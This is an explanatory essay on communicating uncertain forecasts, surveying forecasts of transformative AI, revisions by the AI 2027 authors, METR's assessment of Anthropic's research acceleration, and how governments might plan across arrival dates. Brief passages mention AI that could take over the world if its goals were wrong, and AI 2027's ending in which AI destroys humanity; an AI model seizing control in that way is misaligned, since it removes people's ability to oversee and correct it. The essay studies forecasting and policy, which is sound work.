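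The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range for future deaths than after reading a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies of environmental risks found that 25 to 49 percent of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups on breast cancer screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust, while women with more education wanted to keep the interval.

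Vague expressions of doubt may also affect what people do. The US health authorities changed their wording about vaccines in 2025, and the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports a study that found even small changes like this can affect vaccination behaviour as well as trust. The experiments with ranges give experts good reason to think that a numerical range does little to reduce trust in them. But those experiments only measured what people said they thought, so they don't show whether more of a city's residents will strengthen their homes.

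### Announcing one date

A fixed year helps regulators enforce a change and lets suppliers and customers coordinate it, as with the encryption deadlines. None of the experiments above compared how many organisations act on a deadline with how many act on a range.

However, both advantages come from setting a deadline for people to act. Announcing a date for the event itself adds to neither advantage, and it could damage the official's credibility if the year passes without the event. An official who used the pooled median for A, B and C to announce that the event would come in year 15 would have about a 2 percent chance of being right, and about a 49 percent chance that the event still hadn't happened by the end of that year.

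A sound planning date looks even worse if people mistake it for a forecast. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the planning date in the pooled forecast is just under six years away, and there is about a three in four chance that it will pass before the event happens. If being late is nine times as bad, the chance is 90 percent. Short-term warnings have the same problem. About nine in ten of Japan's strongest Nankai alerts should end without the large earthquake they warn of, even if the seismologists' estimates are exactly right.

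People may still judge a precaution a mistake if the disaster doesn't happen, as many did after the evacuation of Guadeloupe. Some evidence suggests that giving a range softens this judgment. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, ran three studies with invented intelligence reports. Looking back on a forecast, participants tended to blame the forecasters less and find them more credible if the forecast had given a range of probabilities instead of one figure. In one of the studies, however, participants found a single figure more useful for decisions when the probability was low. Officials planning for a disaster that is unlikely in any given year may therefore have to choose between a single figure, which people find more useful beforehand, and a range, which may draw less blame afterward.

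The intelligence studies measured whether people blame a forecaster, but not whether they ignore the next warning. Parkfield's missed earthquake date can't show whether they do, because the instruments there did not depend on residents obeying anyone. To judge whether to announce a confident date, officials would need to know how many more people prepare before it passes and how many give up afterwards. If the date is the median, the event is as likely to come after it as before, so the early gain has to be at least as large as the later loss. If the date is the 25th percentile, the event is three times as likely to come after it as before, so the gain has to be about three times the loss. This calculation counts an event that never happens as one that comes late, so it slightly overstates the gain needed to justify a single date.

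### Five ways to state the same forecast

The next table states the forecasts of A, B and C in five formats. All except the fourth use the equal-weight pool.

| Format | Statement |
|---|---|
| Median alone | "Experts expect the event in about 15 years." |
| Interval | "There is an even chance that the event will come between 6 and 32 years from now." |
| Probability by fixed years | "The chance is 23 percent within 5 years, 40 percent within 10, 62 percent within 20 and 83 percent within 40." |
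| Rival forecasts side by side | "The chance within 10 years is 70 percent according to A, 40 percent according to B and 10 percent according to C." |
| Named scenarios | "Early: within 5 years (23 percent). Middle: in 5 to 20 years (39 percent). Late: after 20 years, or never (38 percent)." |

A median date is the easiest to remember, and the trust experiments suggest that readers would accept it at least as readily as a range or an open disagreement. But they would also think it more certain than it is, and adding "about" would do little to correct that. A median also doesn't show the chance of an early arrival.

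The interval shows the uncertainty and reduces trust only slightly, especially if the median appears beside it. But readers have to guess how the probability is spread within it. Many would probably guess the middle, year 19, though the median is more than four years earlier. The usual 80% interval would be worse here, because it runs from year 2 to some point after year 40, and most people would not see that as a forecast at all.

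Probabilities by fixed years avoid that guess. They let each reader look up the lead time that matters to them, and they can include the chance that the event never happens. In principle, this makes them the best format for a planner. But the experiments above didn't test such a list, and readers might misunderstand it. For instance, someone could add 23 and 40 percent without realising that the second figure includes the first.

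Presenting rival forecasts is the most open way to show why experts disagree. But the studies of conflict suggest that doing so may make the experts look less competent, at least where people expect agreement, and that many readers will merge the figures into a range. Presenting each expert's forecast as a range wouldn't make the experts look more united. In Smithson's *Conflict and Ambiguity*, 395 adults saw conflict even between two ranges with the same midpoint, one inside the other. An organisation can put the pooled figures first and the rival forecasts after them, with a sentence on what the experts disagree about.

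Named scenarios are vivid and help people discuss what they would do in each case, though none of the experiments tested them. Readers may remember one story and forget its probability, particularly if the title contains a year, as *AI 2027* does. Names like "early", "middle" and "late" are duller, but readers are less likely to mistake one possibility for a prediction.

These findings support a statement that separates the deadline from the forecast. If being late is three times as bad as being early, the statement for the three experts could read: "Finish the work within 6 years. There is about a 1 in 4 chance that the event will come by then, an even chance that it will come within 15 years, and a 1 in 6 chance that it will take more than 40 years or never happen." Existing experiments don't show whether people would act on this more than on "expect it in 15 years".

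Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing each format to a different, randomly chosen group and asking when they would start a ten-year project if each year late cost three times as much as each year early. Under the pooled forecast, the right answer is to start immediately. They could then tell every group that 15 years had passed without the event and ask who would keep paying for protection.

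## How widely forecasts of transformative AI differ

Forecasts of transformative AI appear in most of these formats. Some forecasters publish a median, others give a probability for a fixed year, and one group wrote a story with a year in its title. The dates range from 2027 to 2116, but much of that spread comes from people answering different questions.

### The newest forecasts

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys, which ask researchers who publish at the main AI conferences about two events. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The results are slow to appear. The journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025, and the edition published in September 2026 used answers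 from December 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent answers, from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting other events. Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of volunteers, updates its figures continuously. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives his own probabilities in *My AI Opinions* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

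The newest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

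The next table is in order of when people answered, because the events are too different to rank by date.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Median | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Toby Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
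| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | The same event | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | |
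| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotic skills | October 2032 | |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | |
| The same authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

The heads of AI companies usually name a date without giving a probability distribution. According to the Forethought essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that something similar would "possibly" arrive by then and almost certainly by 2030. Taken alone, each statement would suggest a rather different distribution. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the company's prediction precise enough to test,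 and judged it unlikely to come true.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but attaches no probability to that target. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has one of the industry's later forecasts, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

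### What moves the dates

The two medians from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. The survey defines full automation only by what machines *could be built* to do, whereas *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, so on a literal reading of the survey the two dates should be close.

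Different participants answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. Perhaps thinking about a whole occupation brings to mind the parts that are hard to automate. The gap is much smaller at the early end, where the 10th percentiles are 2027 and 2037. A planner for whom being late is nine times as bad as being early would use those dates.

Some forecasters mean deployment when they give a date. Alexander separates the year when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs from the year when it actually does half of them, and gives only a 50 percent chance that the gap will be shorter than ten years. His median for the first is 2034, so his date for the second is probably in the 2040s. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists other events that people call "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point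 could come long before or long after any effect on employment.

The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some participants for the probability that an event will happen by a given year, and others for the year by which it will have a given probability. The invented expert B would answer "40 percent within ten years" to the first kind of question and "year 13" to the second, and both answers would lie on the same curve. Real participants are less consistent. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even for the same definition. A ten-year gap between two surveys may therefore reflect only a difference in their questions.

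The effect of who answers is less clear. On the Forecasting Research Institute's question, experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra were much further apart in their 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99 percent of the remote jobs of that time, though their distributions overlapped a good deal. By March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier, but Kokotajlo's has since moved back toward earlier dates.

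Sarma and colleagues find that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. An individual's forecasts can also be unstable. One forecaster, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first placed his forecast between those of two of its authors, but withdrew the comparison after checking his numbers more carefully. He said his views were not very stable on reflection.

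Conditions attached to a forecast easily get lost when people quote it. The institute's experts gave a median of 2050 *if* AI of the specified kind arrives before 2100, and put the chance of that at 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the median without the condition must be later. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

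The AI Futures Project's condition has the opposite effect. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If someone accepts its reasoning and gives a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival by then, their overall forecast is 35 percent. The group admits that before August some authors assumed no slowdown, although its published notes implied that they had allowed for one. Its earlier and later figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

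### Kokotajlo's forecast since March 2026

In the distribution that Ord reported in March 2026, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 27 percent chance of arrival by 2028, a 28 percent chance during the current US presidential term, and a 35 percent chance during the next.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their forecasts three times since then. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The authors' medians for expert-level AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

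Kokotajlo revised his forecast mainly because of a measure called the time horizon, which the non-profit METR publishes. It measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete at a set success rate. He had thought the horizon doubled every 5.5 months and now thought it doubled every 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take a little over six months at the new rate.

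The dates barely moved in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more methods. One of them uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Let U be today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the automated coder exists, and D the time in which U − 1 doubles. The wait is then

D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for D. The result is 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. But the inputs are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that D is about 3.5 months, which would cut the wait to 15 months. If today's uplift, U, were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought too low, the wait would be 33 months.

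The other new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people had chosen the inputs for every method. They conceded that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the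 acceleration. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives a pace of about 1.7 times normal due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of reaching at least that pace by November below 4 percent.

All the authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. In March, Kokotajlo gave 27 percent for a deadline up to a year later. If his new figure is anywhere near the top of the range, the current presidential term has replaced the next one as the most likely time for this AI to arrive. In that case, a ministry that had planned around the most likely term would have had to change its whole plan within eight months.

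### How firm the November evidence is

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to know by how much.

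METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.24 times the old rate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The low end of METR's range therefore fits what at least one well-informed person expected, but the middle shocked nearly everyone who had published a number.

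Lifland and colleagues used several methods to convert the finding into a date for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff members' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of 1.7, has a median of February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, as the August methods did, but most rely on data from Anthropic, and all would probably be wrong if the company's recent progress turned out to be unusual.

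Others took the news more calmly. Zvi thinks the updates go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear the worst from AI still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes forecasts based on benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that new data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies.

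Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined. Both could even be right about the same company if AI is improving much faster at some kinds of work than at others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives some support to this. Its author now estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, while it seems to be two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Forecasters have to decide which kind of task limits AI research, and the published data don't settle that.

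### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, because the event has not happened. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters do have a small track record on nearer-term questions, which shows errors in both directions.

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The next table compares some of these predictions with the results. It also includes predictions from the AI 2025 forecasting survey, which covered a wider group of people.

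| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| The same test, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies (survey) | about half the result | about twice the forecast |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation for a leading company (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |

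Forecasters in both groups overestimated progress on the coding test and underestimated revenue. This makes it hard to correct AI forecasts by a fixed amount, because adding a year to every forecast would have improved the coding forecasts and worsened the revenue forecasts.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measured quantities had progressed overall at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July, and the August update gave 70 to 90 percent. In the scenario, the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

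The average depends heavily on which measures it includes. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up of software research, which drives the scenario, had reached only 17 percent of its predicted level by the authors' own estimate. A reply on the same page points out that the companies' revenue later overtook the prediction. The critic's point seemed stronger at the time, and it makes the November report more striking, because Lifland and colleagues, using METR's figures, now put research speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

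The Redwood forecaster who described the 20-fold difference had expected a difference of about fourfold, and calls this a key error. Lifland's judgment, by contrast, has sometimes been more accurate than his models. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder. He chose 2030 as his median because he suspected the model had flaws he couldn't see, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate. By November his median for the superhuman AI researcher had fallen from about 2030 to 2027. This record is good evidence that a careful forecaster's median can move three years in a few months, though it can't show who will be right about transformative AI.

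### How *AI 2027* became a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It has two endings, and people slow the race down in only one of them. The year came from Kokotajlo. According to Lifland, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

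By the time AI 2027 came out in April 2025, its authors' median forecasts had moved somewhat later than 2027, though they still thought 2027 was the most likely year. They added a note saying so in November 2025. The original text called the story one of many possible futures, but it also called it the authors' "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy, so readers could reasonably take the title as a forecast.

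The scenario reached a large audience. US Vice President J.D. Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025, while the psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users later that year, two White House advisers treated the question as settled, although 2027 had not yet begun. In *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, Lovely quotes one of them, David Sacks, as saying that the predictions of doom had been wrong, and the other, Sriram Krishnan, as saying that the idea of imminent human-level AI had in effect been disproved.

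Around the turn of the year the authors moved their forecasts later, and Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian report based on the Guardian's, said he had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and had now moved the deadline. But AI destroys humanity in only one of the scenario's endings, and not until 2030, as the article explains further down.

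The reports, which were about Kokotajlo, also said that the authors now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s. That matched his colleague Lifland's median of early 2032, but Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029.

Three months later both men moved their forecasts earlier again. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought in January that the danger had receded, then read in the title of the November update that the "intelligence explosion" will probably happen in 2027 "after all". The authors' views changed a great deal over those months, but they never agreed on one date. In June 2026, between the two announcements, Alexander's median forecast for AI that could do most knowledge work was still 2034.

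In the Forethought essay, Ord predicted that when 2027 came, some people would treat the scenario and the wider community that worries about AI as proved wrong. The November title makes that more likely. Even its most confident author gives at least a 35 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027, and the least confident gives 65 percent.

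## AI policy that does not rest on one date

A ministry that plans around one date for transformative AI has to start again whenever its estimate changes. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how individuals, funders and governments could plan for the whole range of dates instead. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early arrival. He also suspects that people who already work on AI risk do too little that would help if transformative AI came late.

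### Quick work and slow work

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into it than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least prepared. His advice is for governments, civil society and academics. He believes specialists in AI risk already follow it, and that some may have gone beyond hedging and bet on an early date. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the specialists are working on.

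If AI comes late, it will arrive under different political and economic conditions. Ord compares its arrival in 2028 with its arrival in 2035. In 2028 the same US president would probably be in office and the same companies would probably lead the field. By 2035 an investment bubble might have burst and ruined some of those companies, China might have invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from regulators. People who warn about AI might also have lost influence after nine years of predicting something that hadn't happened. Anyone who finds 2035 plausible therefore has reason to rely less on particular officials and companies, and to work on policies that no government would adopt today.

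Late arrival also leaves time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord's main example is his five-year book, which keeps about 80 percent of its value after allowing for the risk that it comes too late. The book is therefore a better choice than a project with immediate results if, finished in time, it would be worth more than about 1.25 times as much.

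The 80 percent comes from Ord's forecast, and other forecasts would lower it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives roughly an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. That is a different event from the one Ord forecasts, but if it is the deadline that matters, the book keeps only half its value. Mixing the two forecasts equally gives a 35 percent chance of being too late, so the book would have to be about one and a half times as good as the quick project to match it.

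Ord's calculation also assumes that all of the book's value comes in year 5. If that value were spread evenly between year 5 and year 12, when Ord's estimated chance of AI arrival reaches 50 percent, the book would keep about 65 percent of it.

Ord adds a reason to prefer quick work. AI safety and governance probably have fewer people working on them now than they will later, so direct work may do more good today. Suppose direct work would normally do half as much good as the book. If the shortage of people raises its value by half, to 0.75V, the book is still slightly better at 0.8V. If the shortage doubles its value, to V, direct work is better.

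Ord guesses that, after both adjustments, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next. He supports this with slow projects he has seen succeed. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 have joined. He almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AI was too close. These cases show that slow work can do a great deal of good, but a fair estimate of the odds would also have to count the organisations and books that failed.

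### Whether most people should work on early arrival

Greenblatt accepts much of Ord's argument but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He thinks effort counts for more in that case because few people are doing the work and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and that people think more practically about things that are close.

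Planners can compare early and late arrival by multiplying the probability of each by its leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does in that case. If early arrival has a 20 percent chance and three times the leverage of late arrival, its weight is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while late arrival's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Early arrival would need more than four times the leverage to outweigh late arrival. For any probability *p* of early arrival, that multiple has to exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*.

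| Chance of early arrival | Leverage above which early arrival gets more weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 35% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 |

Greenblatt's conclusion needs more than fourfold leverage if Ord's figure of 20 percent is right, but any advantage is enough if Greenblatt's own figure of 50 percent is right. Much of their disagreement about what people should do may therefore still be a disagreement about dates, which would make it hard to plan without settling them.

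Greenblatt has another argument that depends less on the forecast. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early. Suppose early-focused work keeps half its value if AI comes late, while late-focused work keeps a tenth of its value if AI comes early. With a 20 percent chance of early arrival and threefold leverage, early-focused work is worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, and late-focused work is worth 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86. The leverage needed for early-focused work to match late-focused work falls from 4 to about 2.2. The fractions are invented, but they show that Greenblatt could be right even on Ord's forecast.

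Work aimed at early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. One reader objected that Anthropic and other AI companies seem to use the possibility of early arrival to justify advancing the technology. Ord worries about claims that will discredit the people who made them if nothing happens for a decade. If early-focused work did harm worth a quarter of its normal value whenever AI came late, it would need leverage of about 5.6.

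The calculation so far is for one person, who can spend a whole career on one case. A funder or a whole field can divide its effort, and the tenth team working on a problem usually adds less than the first. Suppose each doubling of the people working on a case adds the same amount of good. The best division then gives each case a share of people in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, 43 percent of people should work on early arrival and 57 percent on late arrival. With Greenblatt's 50 percent and the same threefold leverage, 75 percent should work on early arrival, which still leaves 25 percent for late arrival.

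The best choice for a newcomer depends on what the rest of the field is doing. Suppose the weights were 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late arrival. If 90 percent of the field already worked on early arrival, a newcomer would do about 12 times as much good by working on late arrival. If only 10 percent did, the newcomer would do almost seven times as much good by working on early arrival. Ord doesn't know the present division, and his readers disagree about it. One of them thinks the field is badly prepared for early arrival because many researchers study problems they could solve only if arrival were late, and too few try to delay the technology. Funders could check part of this by asking the researchers on each project what arrival date they assume.

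### What it costs to prepare too early

In their 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues offer governments a framework for choosing among laws and programmes as well as research projects. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did the primary drafting. Human researchers directed the work and reviewed, fact-checked and revised the text. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and text drafted by those organisations' products doesn't obviously meet that standard. Readers can judge the policy arguments on their merits, but the figures need checking.

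Some of the figures hold up, including the medians from the AI Impacts survey. But a footnote reads as if Metaculus forecasts have shortened from 50 years to five since 2025, whereas a chart in the Forethought essay shows the fall taking about five years.

The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for testing laboratories and skilled staff earlier than necessary, but they would have been useful anyway.

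Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing arguments. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Rules written too soon may burden new companies more than large ones, discourage developers from publishing their models, and prevent people from using AI for defence. They may also deter research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. A large enough imagined disaster can also seem to justify almost any precaution.

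Suppose an office costs £100 million a year and guards against a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000, but nobody could measure so small a change. Supporters should at least have to explain how the office would prevent the disaster and what evidence would persuade them to close it. Opponents who warn of lost innovation can't measure that loss either.

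In their review, Sarma and colleagues look for measures that do reasonably well whenever AI arrives. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and international forums. All of them would also be useful if future AI worked quite differently from today's. Other measures make sense only on one timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI arrives early, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it arrives late. Sarma and colleagues ask decision makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

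This advice is sound for cheap measures, but it doesn't cover important policies that would help if transformative AI arrived on one date and do harm if it arrived on another. Ord gives an example in the Forethought essay. American export controls on advanced chips may hold China back if transformative AI comes soon. By 2035, however, Chinese companies would have had 13 years to build their own chip industry, and the controls would have given them a strong reason to do it.

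Suppose the controls bring a gain of 1 if AI comes early and a loss of 0.5 if it comes late. They are then worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is more than one in three. A government that put the chance at 20 percent would reject them, and one that put it at 50 percent would adopt them. Measures that are useful whatever the date cannot replace that choice, so the government has to weigh the forecasts or look for a version of the policy that does less harm if AI comes late.

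### Different timing for security, research and jobs

An AI system may be able to do something years before many people use it for that purpose, and society may take longer still to change. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend different timing for different policies.

| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous ability, before release | The danger begins when the model exists |
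| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Training people and building computing centres take years |
| Jobs and welfare | When employment, wages or productivity change, using systems built beforehand | Officials can observe these effects |

The security advice is the most convincing. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is worrying before anyone sells it, so officials need access to models before release and staff who can test them. Sarma and colleagues tell governments to assume the earlier credible dates, because being surprised by a dangerous ability would do far more harm than building a laboratory too soon. Under the cost rule for planning dates, a planner should also choose an early percentile when preparing too late is so much worse than preparing too early. The review also warns that a test result alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because attackers face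 practical obstacles outside the laboratory.

The review's case for supporting AI research at a steady pace is weaker. Sarma and colleagues are right that stopping and restarting programmes with each new forecast would waste money. But public support for more powerful AI might make it arrive sooner, and a government that isn't ready may not want that. Elsewhere, the review asks forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different investment choices, which assumes that investment can affect the date. A government could keep training researchers whatever the forecast, but base subsidies for the largest computing centres on the expected timing.

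Waiting for evidence works better for jobs, because officials can see unemployment rising and respond to its actual size. But they can respond quickly only if a system is already in place. According to the review, better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that follow workers between jobs need years of legislation and administration. If a new insurance scheme takes four years to set up and most of the job losses come within two, waiting for the losses leaves people without help for at least two years. Retraining may also fail if AI replaces many kinds of office work at once, because there may be no comparable jobs to train for.

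A government that doesn't know when AI will start to replace workers can still plan as if it will happen early. It can pass a law to support people who lose their jobs and build the system to pay them, because both cost relatively little. It doesn't have to make the large payments until the job losses happen.

Even cheap measures may take too long. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend will not be finished in time if the company leaders who expect human-level AI within one to four years are right. They advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. On that timeline, a testing team that borrows experts for six months may be more useful than a larger institute that opens in five years.

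### Reviews, trip wires and company thresholds

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for the most extreme possibilities of advanced AI arriving early the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review also recommends observable triggers for reassessing those plans, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume late arrival.

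In the same review, however, Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has produced a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

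One official could truthfully report that AI had passed the software trigger while another truthfully reported that it was nowhere near, if they looked at different kinds of work. Redwood estimates that a model with a ten-hour limit on METR's tasks could complete about five working weeks of easily checked work, but only three to five hours of ordinary company work.

"Human-level AI" would be an even worse trigger. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but as the mist thickens around them they can't agree on when they entered it. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already counted as artificial general intelligence. Ord would set a higher standard, but he accepts that the point is debatable.

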